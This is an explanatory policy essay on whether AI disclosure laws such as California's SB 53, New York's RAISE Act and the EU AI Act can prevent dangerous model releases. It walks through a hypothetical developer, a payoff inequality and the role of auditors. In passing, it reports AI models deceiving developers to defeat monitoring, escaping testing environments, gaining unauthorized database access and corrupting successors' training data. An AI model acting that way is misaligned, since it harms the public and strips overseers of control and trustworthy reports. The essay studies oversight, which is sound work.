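# Can disclosure rules prevent harmful releases of software and AI?

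## What disclosure rules require and what they leave to the developer

Disclosure-based regulation governs risky products by making companies publish or file information about them. A company that sells shares issues a prospectus, a food company prints a nutrition label, and a carmaker posts a safety rating on the window of a new car, but each company still decides whether to sell. California's SB 53 has applied this method to the most advanced AI models since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply in 2027, and the European Union has imposed documentation duties on AI developers since August 2025.

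These laws raise a question that is older than AI. If a company builds a dangerous product, studies it properly and truthfully files every paper the law requires, can anyone stop the release? Release means making software or an AI model available outside the company that developed it, as a service or a download. Internal use, meaning running the model inside that company, usually comes earlier. The honest company is the hard case for a disclosure rule, because a regulator can punish a lie in a filing without having to judge the product but has nothing to punish when the filing is truthful.

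### Who may say no, and when

A disclosure rule legally requires a company to publish or file information about a product, but gives no one the power to block the release because of what the company discloses. Customers may read the filing and decline to buy, and an official alarmed by it can warn people but cannot stop the release.

Under an approval rule, by contrast, a company may not release a product until an authority has judged it acceptable. Most countries regulate new medicines this way. The state can refuse a product before anyone outside the company's trials has used it.

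A gatekeeper is a private third party, such as an auditor, whose cooperation a company needs and who can stop misconduct by withholding it. If the company can release its product whatever the auditor concludes, the auditor provides information but is not a gatekeeper, even if the audit is independent.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under liability alone, nobody outside the company blocks a release in advance. A court decides afterwards how much the company owes, and a company that expects to lose in court may decide that the release is not worth it.

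*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, divides the main American proposals for AI regulation a little differently, into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing corresponds to an approval rule. Registration sends information to the government, rather than to the public as disclosure does. A registration rule need not give the government the power to refuse a release, so it often belongs with disclosure when the question is who can stop one.

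Guha and colleagues compare the instruments by whether each is feasible, both technically and for the agency that has to run it. They find disclosure the easiest to set up. The company collects the information, and an agency that does not know how developers build a language model can still demand everything "relevant" or "material". Disclosure also needs less agreement among legislators. Those who cannot agree that the harms of police facial recognition outweigh its benefits, as a ban would require, may still agree that the public should know which police departments use it. For registration, Guha and colleagues doubt that the criteria for who must register would match the actual risk, and they expect evasion. Licensing requires standards that are hard to write for a technology with so many uses, and it may protect established companies from competitors. Auditing can be effective but costs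 more, and it depends on auditors whose independence is difficult to secure.

In this account, companies can disclose only what they are able to find out, and a rule that makes developers predict the effects of their own systems will produce unreliable answers. Disclosure also requires someone to check the filings. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States entered public service in 2022, which weakens any scheme that relies on expert officials. Guha and colleagues also warn of "regulatory mismatch", where companies comply with a rule and the harm continues because the rule never addressed it. This could happen when a company honestly discloses that its product is dangerous and then releases it.

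### Truthful description and merit review in securities law

The difference between the two approaches is easiest to see in American securities law, which contains both. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company that offers shares to the public to file a registration statement and give buyers a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. The federal regulator, since 1934 the Securities and Exchange Commission, can halt an offering if the registration statement is false or omits something important, but not because the investment is a poor one. The Act also makes it unlawful to tell buyers that the regulator has approved the shares. A company with no profits and a plan that will probably fail may still sell its stock if the prospectus discloses these facts.

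Some states had already gone further. Kansas passed a securities law in 1911 that let the state's bank commissioner turn away a company if he thought its terms unfair or its shares unlikely to give a fair return. Lawyers call this merit review. Some state laws still provide for it, although in 1996 Congress exempted shares listed on the main national exchanges. Critics often cite its best-known use, in 1980, when Massachusetts officials barred the public sale of Apple's first share offering in their state because they considered the shares too risky. Merit review lets officials block good offerings as well as bad ones. The federal law avoids that mistake but lets through offerings that a competent official would have stopped.

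The first federal disclosure rules were limited. Mary Graham writes in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, that the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide for standardized reports and did not cover railroads or banks. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". But under the original 1933 Act, a company had to wait 20 days after filing before it could sell its shares, and the regulator could use that time to demand corrections. Buyers could also sue over a false registration statement. The AI law SB 53 has no waiting period and gives the public no right to sue over a false report.

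### What SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

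The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

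A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and how it reviews all of this when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

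The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. A company that already publishes a "system card", the technical document that often accompanies a new model, can include the information there.

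A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers in the trained model) or after the developer loses control of the model. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,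 the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

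The Act gives some protection to employees who speak up, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and must normally share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek a court injunction, which is the only kind of injunction the Act provides for.

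Penalties reach $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer therefore has duties under the main part of the Act but faces no civil penalty under it.

The bill was stricter earlier in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists the changes made by then in response to opponents. The legislature had removed requirements for independent audits from 2030 and for public release of risk assessments for internal use, along with whistleblower protection for contractors. It had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. It had also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those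 that cause actual harm, which affects how early the state can learn of a problem. Several of the removed provisions would have given outsiders more information, but none would have let an official refuse a release.

### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Wharton's *SB 53*, a commentary from its Accountable AI Lab, lists the earlier version's penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each repeat. The governor then negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. They brought the law's thresholds and much of its wording into line with California's, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third state law built on the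 same template.

The European rules, part of the EU's AI Act, apply to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training a model used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts additional duties on its provider.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
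|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Filed company statement from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 |
| Threshold for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
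| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines by the Commission |
| Main addition to the California model | | Supervising office that can write rules | Yearly independent audit | Technical documentation for regulators on request; duty to reduce systemic risks |

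The RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to give only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contact persons, and includes nothing about the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a nearly identical clause. This is what Guha and colleagues call registration, and an official cannot reject a statement because they think the model is too dangerous.

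New York gives its regulator more discretion than California does. The new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements. It must also approve any departure from the quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risk, whereas a developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state. Illinois requires developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

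Much of the information that European rules require never reaches the public. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, developers must keep technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation and hand it to the authorities "upon request". They must also supply other documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer may argue in the notification that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument, but its decision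 determines only which duties apply.

The AI Act is more than a disclosure rule because it also requires developers of these larger models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### One honest developer and one dangerous model

The following example shows who can block a release under SB 53. A hypothetical company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In testing, it finds that the model can give a person with some laboratory training expert-level help towards a biological weapon. The model's safeguards block most such requests but fail against a patient user. The managers believe the model's benefits outweigh this risk, and they want to release it while complying fully with the law.

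*Training.* The company does not have to get permission to start training or to tell the state that it has started. Its safety framework must be on its website. At this stage, its managers and directors can stop the project, and perhaps so can an investor or a supplier of computing power with enough leverage, but no government official can.

*Internal use.* Engineers begin to use the unfinished model in their own work. Within three months the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of the risks from that use. The summary need not include the finding about weapons, because that finding concerns outside users. If the summary alarmed the office's staff, they would have to keep it secure and could not issue an order, so the decision would remain with the company. The Act lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature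 and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention these summaries.

A member of the safety team who considers a release reckless can write to the Attorney General, and the Act protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. If the company fires her for it, a court can grant an injunction against the retaliation, but this would protect her job without stopping the release. The Attorney General can look for a violation of the Act but may find none. A complaint through the company's internal channel is more likely to stop the release, because it will reach the directors, who can cancel it. However, the company only has to show them complaints once a quarter, and the release may happen before then.

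The company puts the model online and publishes the transparency report at the same time. The Act allows this, since the report is due "before, or concurrently with" release. In the report, the company summarizes the assessment and its result and discloses that no outside evaluator took part, which is all the Act requires on that point. It may redact the details about weapons on grounds of public safety. Customers can now refuse to use the model because of what they read in the report, and journalists and politicians can cite it to press the company to withdraw the model, but none of them could have used the report this way before release. If the company released the model as a download, withdrawing it will not recover the copies people already have.

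*Harm.* Months later someone uses the model to make a weapon, and more than 50 people die. The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may forward it. Neither the office nor the Attorney General can use SB 53 to order the model taken offline. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the victims' families may sue under ordinary law, and a court may eventually make the company pay.

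If the company kept to its own framework, it has not broken the Act and owes no penalty. Other laws might have given someone a way to intervene, but SB 53 did not. Wharton calls SB 53 "preventive, not punitive" because its duties come before any harm. Most of them do, but whether they prevent anything in a case like this one depends on people reacting to what they read. Before the release, only people who worked for the company could read the findings.

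### A framework that the developer writes for itself

The proviso about the framework takes SB 53 beyond disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply is a violation even if the developer admits it. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. Before 2026, no California AI safety statute penalized a developer for breaking one, but the Attorney General can now sue.

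How much this restrains the company in the example depends on what it wrote in its framework. Suppose it promised not to release a model capable of expert-level help with weapons until the model's safeguards had withstood a specified test. The safeguards failed, so the release is a violation. But the Act's remedy is a financial penalty, which the Attorney General must win in court, probably long after the release. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.05% of this company's yearly revenue. Several violations could multiply the penalty, and a public lawsuit by the state would also damage the company.

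If the framework says that senior managers will consider the test results, weigh them against the benefits and decide, the company has complied once they have done so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The Act requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to thresholds and safeguards, but it does not set a level of danger above which a release is unlawful.

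A developer can also change its framework. Read literally, the law lets it drop the strict promise, release the model, and publish the new version with a justification up to 30 days later. The Attorney General could fairly reply that the published version still applied on the day of release. The developer would also have trouble with its transparency report, which must summarize the steps taken under the framework and must not mislead. But neither objection applies if the developer openly publishes the weaker framework first and releases the model the next day.

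Companies' lawyers also have good reason to prefer general language in these frameworks. The law penalizes a developer for breaking a specific commitment but not for never making one, and the more exact a commitment is, the easier it is for the Attorney General to prove that the developer broke it. But frameworks are public, so customers and researchers can compare them, and a developer whose framework is much vaguer than its competitors' may have to explain why.

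New York tries to reduce vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in the framework, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's new office can write rules to implement the Act, and could probably use that power to require a fuller account of a company's danger thresholds. The Act does not appear to let the office set those thresholds or block the release of a model that exceeds them.

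## The case for disclosure

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, and its supporters argue for starting this way. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harm and to build a full shutdown capability into their models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his veto statement, in which he asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a group of experts on the subject.

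The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), makes the fullest argument for disclosure. It endorses no particular bill, but SB 53 names the report's principles as one of its sources, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

### Information before stricter rules

Bommasani and colleagues start from the "evidence dilemma", a term used by an international panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If lawmakers restrict AI early, on thin evidence, the restrictions may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

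SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can end up covering the wrong models. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer when a user asked a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. SB 53's similar threshold has the same weakness. But this mistake does less harm in a disclosure rule, where some information is lost, than in an approval rule, where the wrong criteria can keep useful products off the market or certify dangerous ones.

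The proposed solution to the dilemma is to start with laws that produce evidence, most of which the developers hold. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored the major developers on what they told the public. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

Supporters of disclosure also cite the history of tobacco and oil. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. If the companies had been required to publish their research, legislators and customers could have acted on it much sooner.

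These cases are better evidence for disclosure as a first stage than as a substitute for other rules. The first American regulation of cigarettes was a 1966 disclosure rule that required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings. The report's examples of successful regulation are pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts, and in each case the state eventually restricted what companies could sell. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government made belts compulsory in new cars in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal".

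*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, repeats the argument with another year of experience. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second is not independent support for the first. By November 2026, some of the hypothetical dangers had become real. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The Carnegie report still recommends trusting developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says more should follow.

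People who disagree about later regulatory steps can often agree on disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should, for now, mainly reduce uncertainty about the risks. They think some transparency requirements are warranted, but say they may disagree about anything stricter. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

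California may already be moving to the next stage, roughly as supporters of disclosure had proposed. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) links the recommendations to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments, and to companies' plans to have AI build its own successors. The recommendations may therefore be largely a response to events rather than to disclosure filings.

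### How a filing could stop a release

When a dangerous model is ready for release, disclosure can help only if it changes the developer's decision or gives someone else a reason to use a power they already have, because better laws would come too late.

Disclosure rules can first help prevent a harmful release while the company is preparing the filing. To summarize a risk assessment, someone has to collect the test results, and a manager has to approve a description of them meant for outside readers. A problem that a few engineers knew about may then reach the person who can delay the launch. This can happen even if no outsider ever reads the filing. However, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish may discourage companies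 from examining themselves too closely. SB 53 sets no minimum set of tests, so a company can often avoid an unwelcome result by not running a test that would reveal it.

Staff can act next, because they see the findings before the public does. In 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report risks in good faith even when no law has been broken, since a company can release a dangerous model against its own policy without breaking any statute. SB 53 protects some reports of this kind, but late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers. Winshell (2025) therefore thinks the law offers less protection than it appears to, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

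Customers, investors and journalists usually can't read a company's disclosures until they are published. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) describes how disclosure works in securities markets. A filing turns what a company privately knows into facts that auditors, banks, reporters and courts can check and use. A bank can refuse a loan because of a filing, and a shareholder can sue over one. In AI, the readers would include hospitals and government departments choosing a supplier. Since the report may appear only on the day of release, these readers' reactions can prevent that release only if managers anticipate them.

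When a company publishes a promise, the Attorney General can enforce it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the law's central purpose as turning years of voluntary commitments into duties. Critics have already accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, which the company disputes. But companies also have a reason to promise less if their promises can be enforced. In a list of criticisms reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its older safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding provisions on internal use. He also says that the latest version of the older policy drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control.

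Under the ban on false statements, a company that finds a danger in its model has to admit it, fix it or risk a penalty for lying. Without the ban, the company could release the model and deny the problem. If managers think no customer would buy the model after reading an honest report, the ban may be enough to make them fix the danger. But if they think customers will buy it anyway, they can disclose the danger and release the model without fixing it.

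Disclosure may also give officials the information they need to apply other laws. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sending incident reports to agencies that already have authority in the relevant field, so that the state does not need a new power over AI for every new harm. For example, a report about a medical product could go to a health regulator. When a graduate student's program disabled thousands of machines in 1988, prosecutors used a computer fraud statute passed two years earlier, but the damage had already been done. To act sooner, officials would need reports of near misses. SB 53 requires few of those, and Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that its high bar for reportable incidents may limit what governments learn.

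### When the prospect of exposure is enough

Several of these routes depend on managers foreseeing a reaction and deciding to avoid it. A simple inequality describes when a company that cares only about money would do so. It will hold back a release if

pC + qF > G

Here G is the gain from releasing now instead of fixing the problem first. The chance that the danger becomes known is p, and C is what the company then loses, for instance in cancelled contracts or a lower share price. The chance of a penalty is q, and F is its size.

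In this example, the company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model that can help with a biological weapon. Releasing the model now, instead of spending a few months on better safeguards, is worth $60 million to the company, but it would lose $200 million if the danger became widely known. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative, except for the fine, F, which is SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

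Without a duty to disclose, the managers might put the chance of exposure at 10%. The expected loss is then $20 million, and they release the product. If they must publish an honest summary that customers and journalists will read, the chance might rise to 40%. The expected loss is then $80 million, and waiting is more profitable, even though the company has broken no law and no one has threatened a penalty.

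| Illustrative case | p | pC | q | qF | G | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure duty | 10% | $20m | 0 | 0 | $60m | Release |
| Honest report, widely read | 40% | $80m | 0 | 0 | $60m | Wait |
| Honest report, little read | 15% | $30m | 0 | 0 | $60m | Release |
| Little-read report, and the release breaks the company's framework | 15% | $30m | 50% | $0.5m | $60m | Release |
| Honest report, widely read, with a rival about to take the market | 40% | $80m | 0 | 0 | $250m | Release |

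The inequality implies that the company waits when the chance of exposure, p, is above (G − qF)/C. Without a penalty, this threshold is 30%. A 50% chance of a $1 million penalty lowers it only to 29.75%. If the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, a 50% chance of a penalty would deter the release only if the penalty exceeded $80 million, so the Attorney General would have to prove more than 80 separate violations at the maximum rate. The penalties in SB 53 are therefore too small to stop a valuable release by themselves, but they can still affect the chance of exposure by making the report honest.

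Disclosure mainly raises p. It also raises q above zero, but only for a company that lies, files nothing or breaks its framework. The legislature sets F. Disclosure could raise or lower C. Customers who can compare several developers' reports can more easily leave the worst developer, and Bommasani and colleagues hope that this will produce a "race to the top" in safety. A company that published a warning will also find it hard to tell a court that it did not know about the danger. But customers may forgive a company that was open with them.

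Disclosure has little effect on G, which depends on the market and on how close the competitors are. In the last row of the table, G is larger than C, so the company would release the model even if everyone were certain to learn of the danger. Deaths enter the inequality only through what they would cost the company. Real managers may care about much more than money, and some will hold back a release even when G is larger than C. Most of the evidence on how companies generally respond to publication comes from other industries.

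### What a useful filing would contain

Whether p rises depends on what the filing contains. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not specify what information about that use the summaries must include. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap for models that do "privileged tasks" inside the developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's systems. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could corrupt its successor's training data or put weaknesses into the company's code. Charnock and colleagues include models that the public can also use, since releasing a model does not make its internal use safer.

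The proposed disclosures cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, its safeguards and its internal rules. Many of the questions have short factual answers. Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? Which uses does the company forbid? Has it tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it? Roughly how many employees have access?

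If a company will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first:

- the worrying behaviours it monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones in the areas that matter for risk
- the safeguards on its internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how

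The hypothetical company could leave the weapons finding out of its summary of internal risks. Under the second item, it would have to report a large jump in ability over its public models, so the Office of Emergency Services could learn of the finding before release, in time to find an agency that might be able to act.

Some of these answers would help competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a general public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. A confidential filing may help officials, but customers and journalists cannot react to it, so it has little effect on p in the inequality. A short delay before publication, which the paper suggests for some information about new models, would preserve more of the public's influence than confidentiality does.

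The paper recommends that companies file a new report after any significant change in their internal use of AI, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Developers continually retrain and reconnect internal models, which have no launch day to trigger a report, and in 90 days a company could give a model much more freedom than it had at the last report. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal to tie reports to the developer's "safety case", its structured argument that a system is safe enough. The company would report whenever something invalidated that argument, and the report would be much longer after a large jump in ability than after an uneventful quarter.

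They accept that outsiders would struggle to check any of this, since a developer could understate the risks of a model that nobody else can use. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could later expose a lie. That seems optimistic when F is $1 million and the evidence is on the company's own computers. The record will deter a developer that expects an employee or an investigator to compare it with the facts someday.

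### Costs, free speech and disclosure for show

Reporting takes staff and money, which a large company can spare more easily than a small one. A legal commentary on the California Report, Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, warned of higher compliance costs and a loss of competitive advantage for companies that had to reveal how they acquire data. Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers already produce much of the information for their own purposes. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process, but they have not measured the cost.

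Thresholds, such as the revenue test in SB 53, are the stronger reply to the concern about small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a spending test instead, such as more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for training operations will cover more and more small companies, while a high spending threshold will continue to exempt them.

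But exempting a company also exempts its models. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that SB 53's computing threshold missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their own test would miss dangerous models if developers that spend less became able to build them, and say they have no very good answer to this.

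The legal objection could do more damage, because a court that accepted it could strike down the duty to publish. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

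Much depends on how strictly the court examines the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possible tests. SpaceXAI wants "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. The lower court applied an intermediate test, under which the state must have a valid interest in the disclosure. California wants the lenient "rational basis" test. A broad ruling against the state could threaten SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue, which could let them delay a law they eventually have to obey.

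California argues that buyers need the information its AI disclosure law requires. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that the state claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit publisher, supported the state in a brief described in IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity': Elon Musk Loses Crucial Round in Court Battle*. Courts have long let governments require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products, and the publisher argued that a description of training data fits that category. To show what happens without such rules, it said that after a court struck down a disclosure law for pregnancy centres in 2018, one of its journalists spent more than a year piecing together how similar centres in Florida operated.

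The state seems to be winning so far. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But a win for AB 2013 would not settle whether SB 53 is lawful, because whether a model creates a catastrophic risk is partly a judgment, unlike the date on which a company collected its data. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are less willing to uphold duties to publish "highly subjective" statements. A safety law is easier to defend if it requires companies to disclose test results and describe their safeguards, as most of Charnock and colleagues' questions would, than if it makes them declare their own products dangerous.

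Other critics think disclosure rules may survive in court but achieve nothing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly risk summaries could become "a mere administrative formality", since developers must file them even when nothing has changed. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute describes two of California's AI disclosure laws as retreats from stricter regulation. Disclosure may delay more effective rules if it lets a legislature claim it has already dealt with a danger.

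Bommasani and colleagues call this worry "transparency washing". They recommend making information public wherever possible, so that reporters and researchers can use it when officials do not. They also recommend that governments decide in advance how to analyse and act on it. SB 53 follows this advice only in part, because it keeps the summaries of internal risk secret and requires no decision based on them. A longer report when risk has changed, and a brief one when it has not, would answer some of Reason's complaint.

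None of this lets a reader check whether a report is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement depends on media reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The California Report had asked for outside verification, but the legislature removed mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on who may audit AI systems and how independent auditors must be, but neither requires a developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

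## The case for outside auditors

Supporters of outside audits want someone independent to examine an AI developer before anyone relies on what it says about itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new laws on AI auditors, argued that the public cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

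A stricter version of this view holds that an auditor is a gatekeeper only if it can also withhold a signature that the company needs.

### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out the theory behind outside auditing in his 1986 article *Gatekeepers*. He noted that some people break the law despite the penalties because they don't expect to get caught or could never pay the fine. Lawmakers may do better to put pressure on someone whose help the wrongdoer needs. An accountant who certifies a fraudulent company's books earns a fee but gets little of the money from the fraud, so a penalty far too small to deter the company may still deter the accountant.

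Kraakman thought it worth making gatekeepers, such as auditors, legally responsible for stopping misconduct only where ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct and gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to refuse to cooperate with it. The gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and to prevent it even if the wrongdoer resists or tries to go to someone else.

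To detect problems, an AI auditor would need to see the test results that the company left out of its report, examine the model with and without its safeguards, and talk privately with the staff who ran the tests. The auditor can prevent a release only if it controls something that the company cannot get elsewhere. Refusing to sign achieves little if the company can hire a more lenient auditor the following week or legally release the model without a signature.

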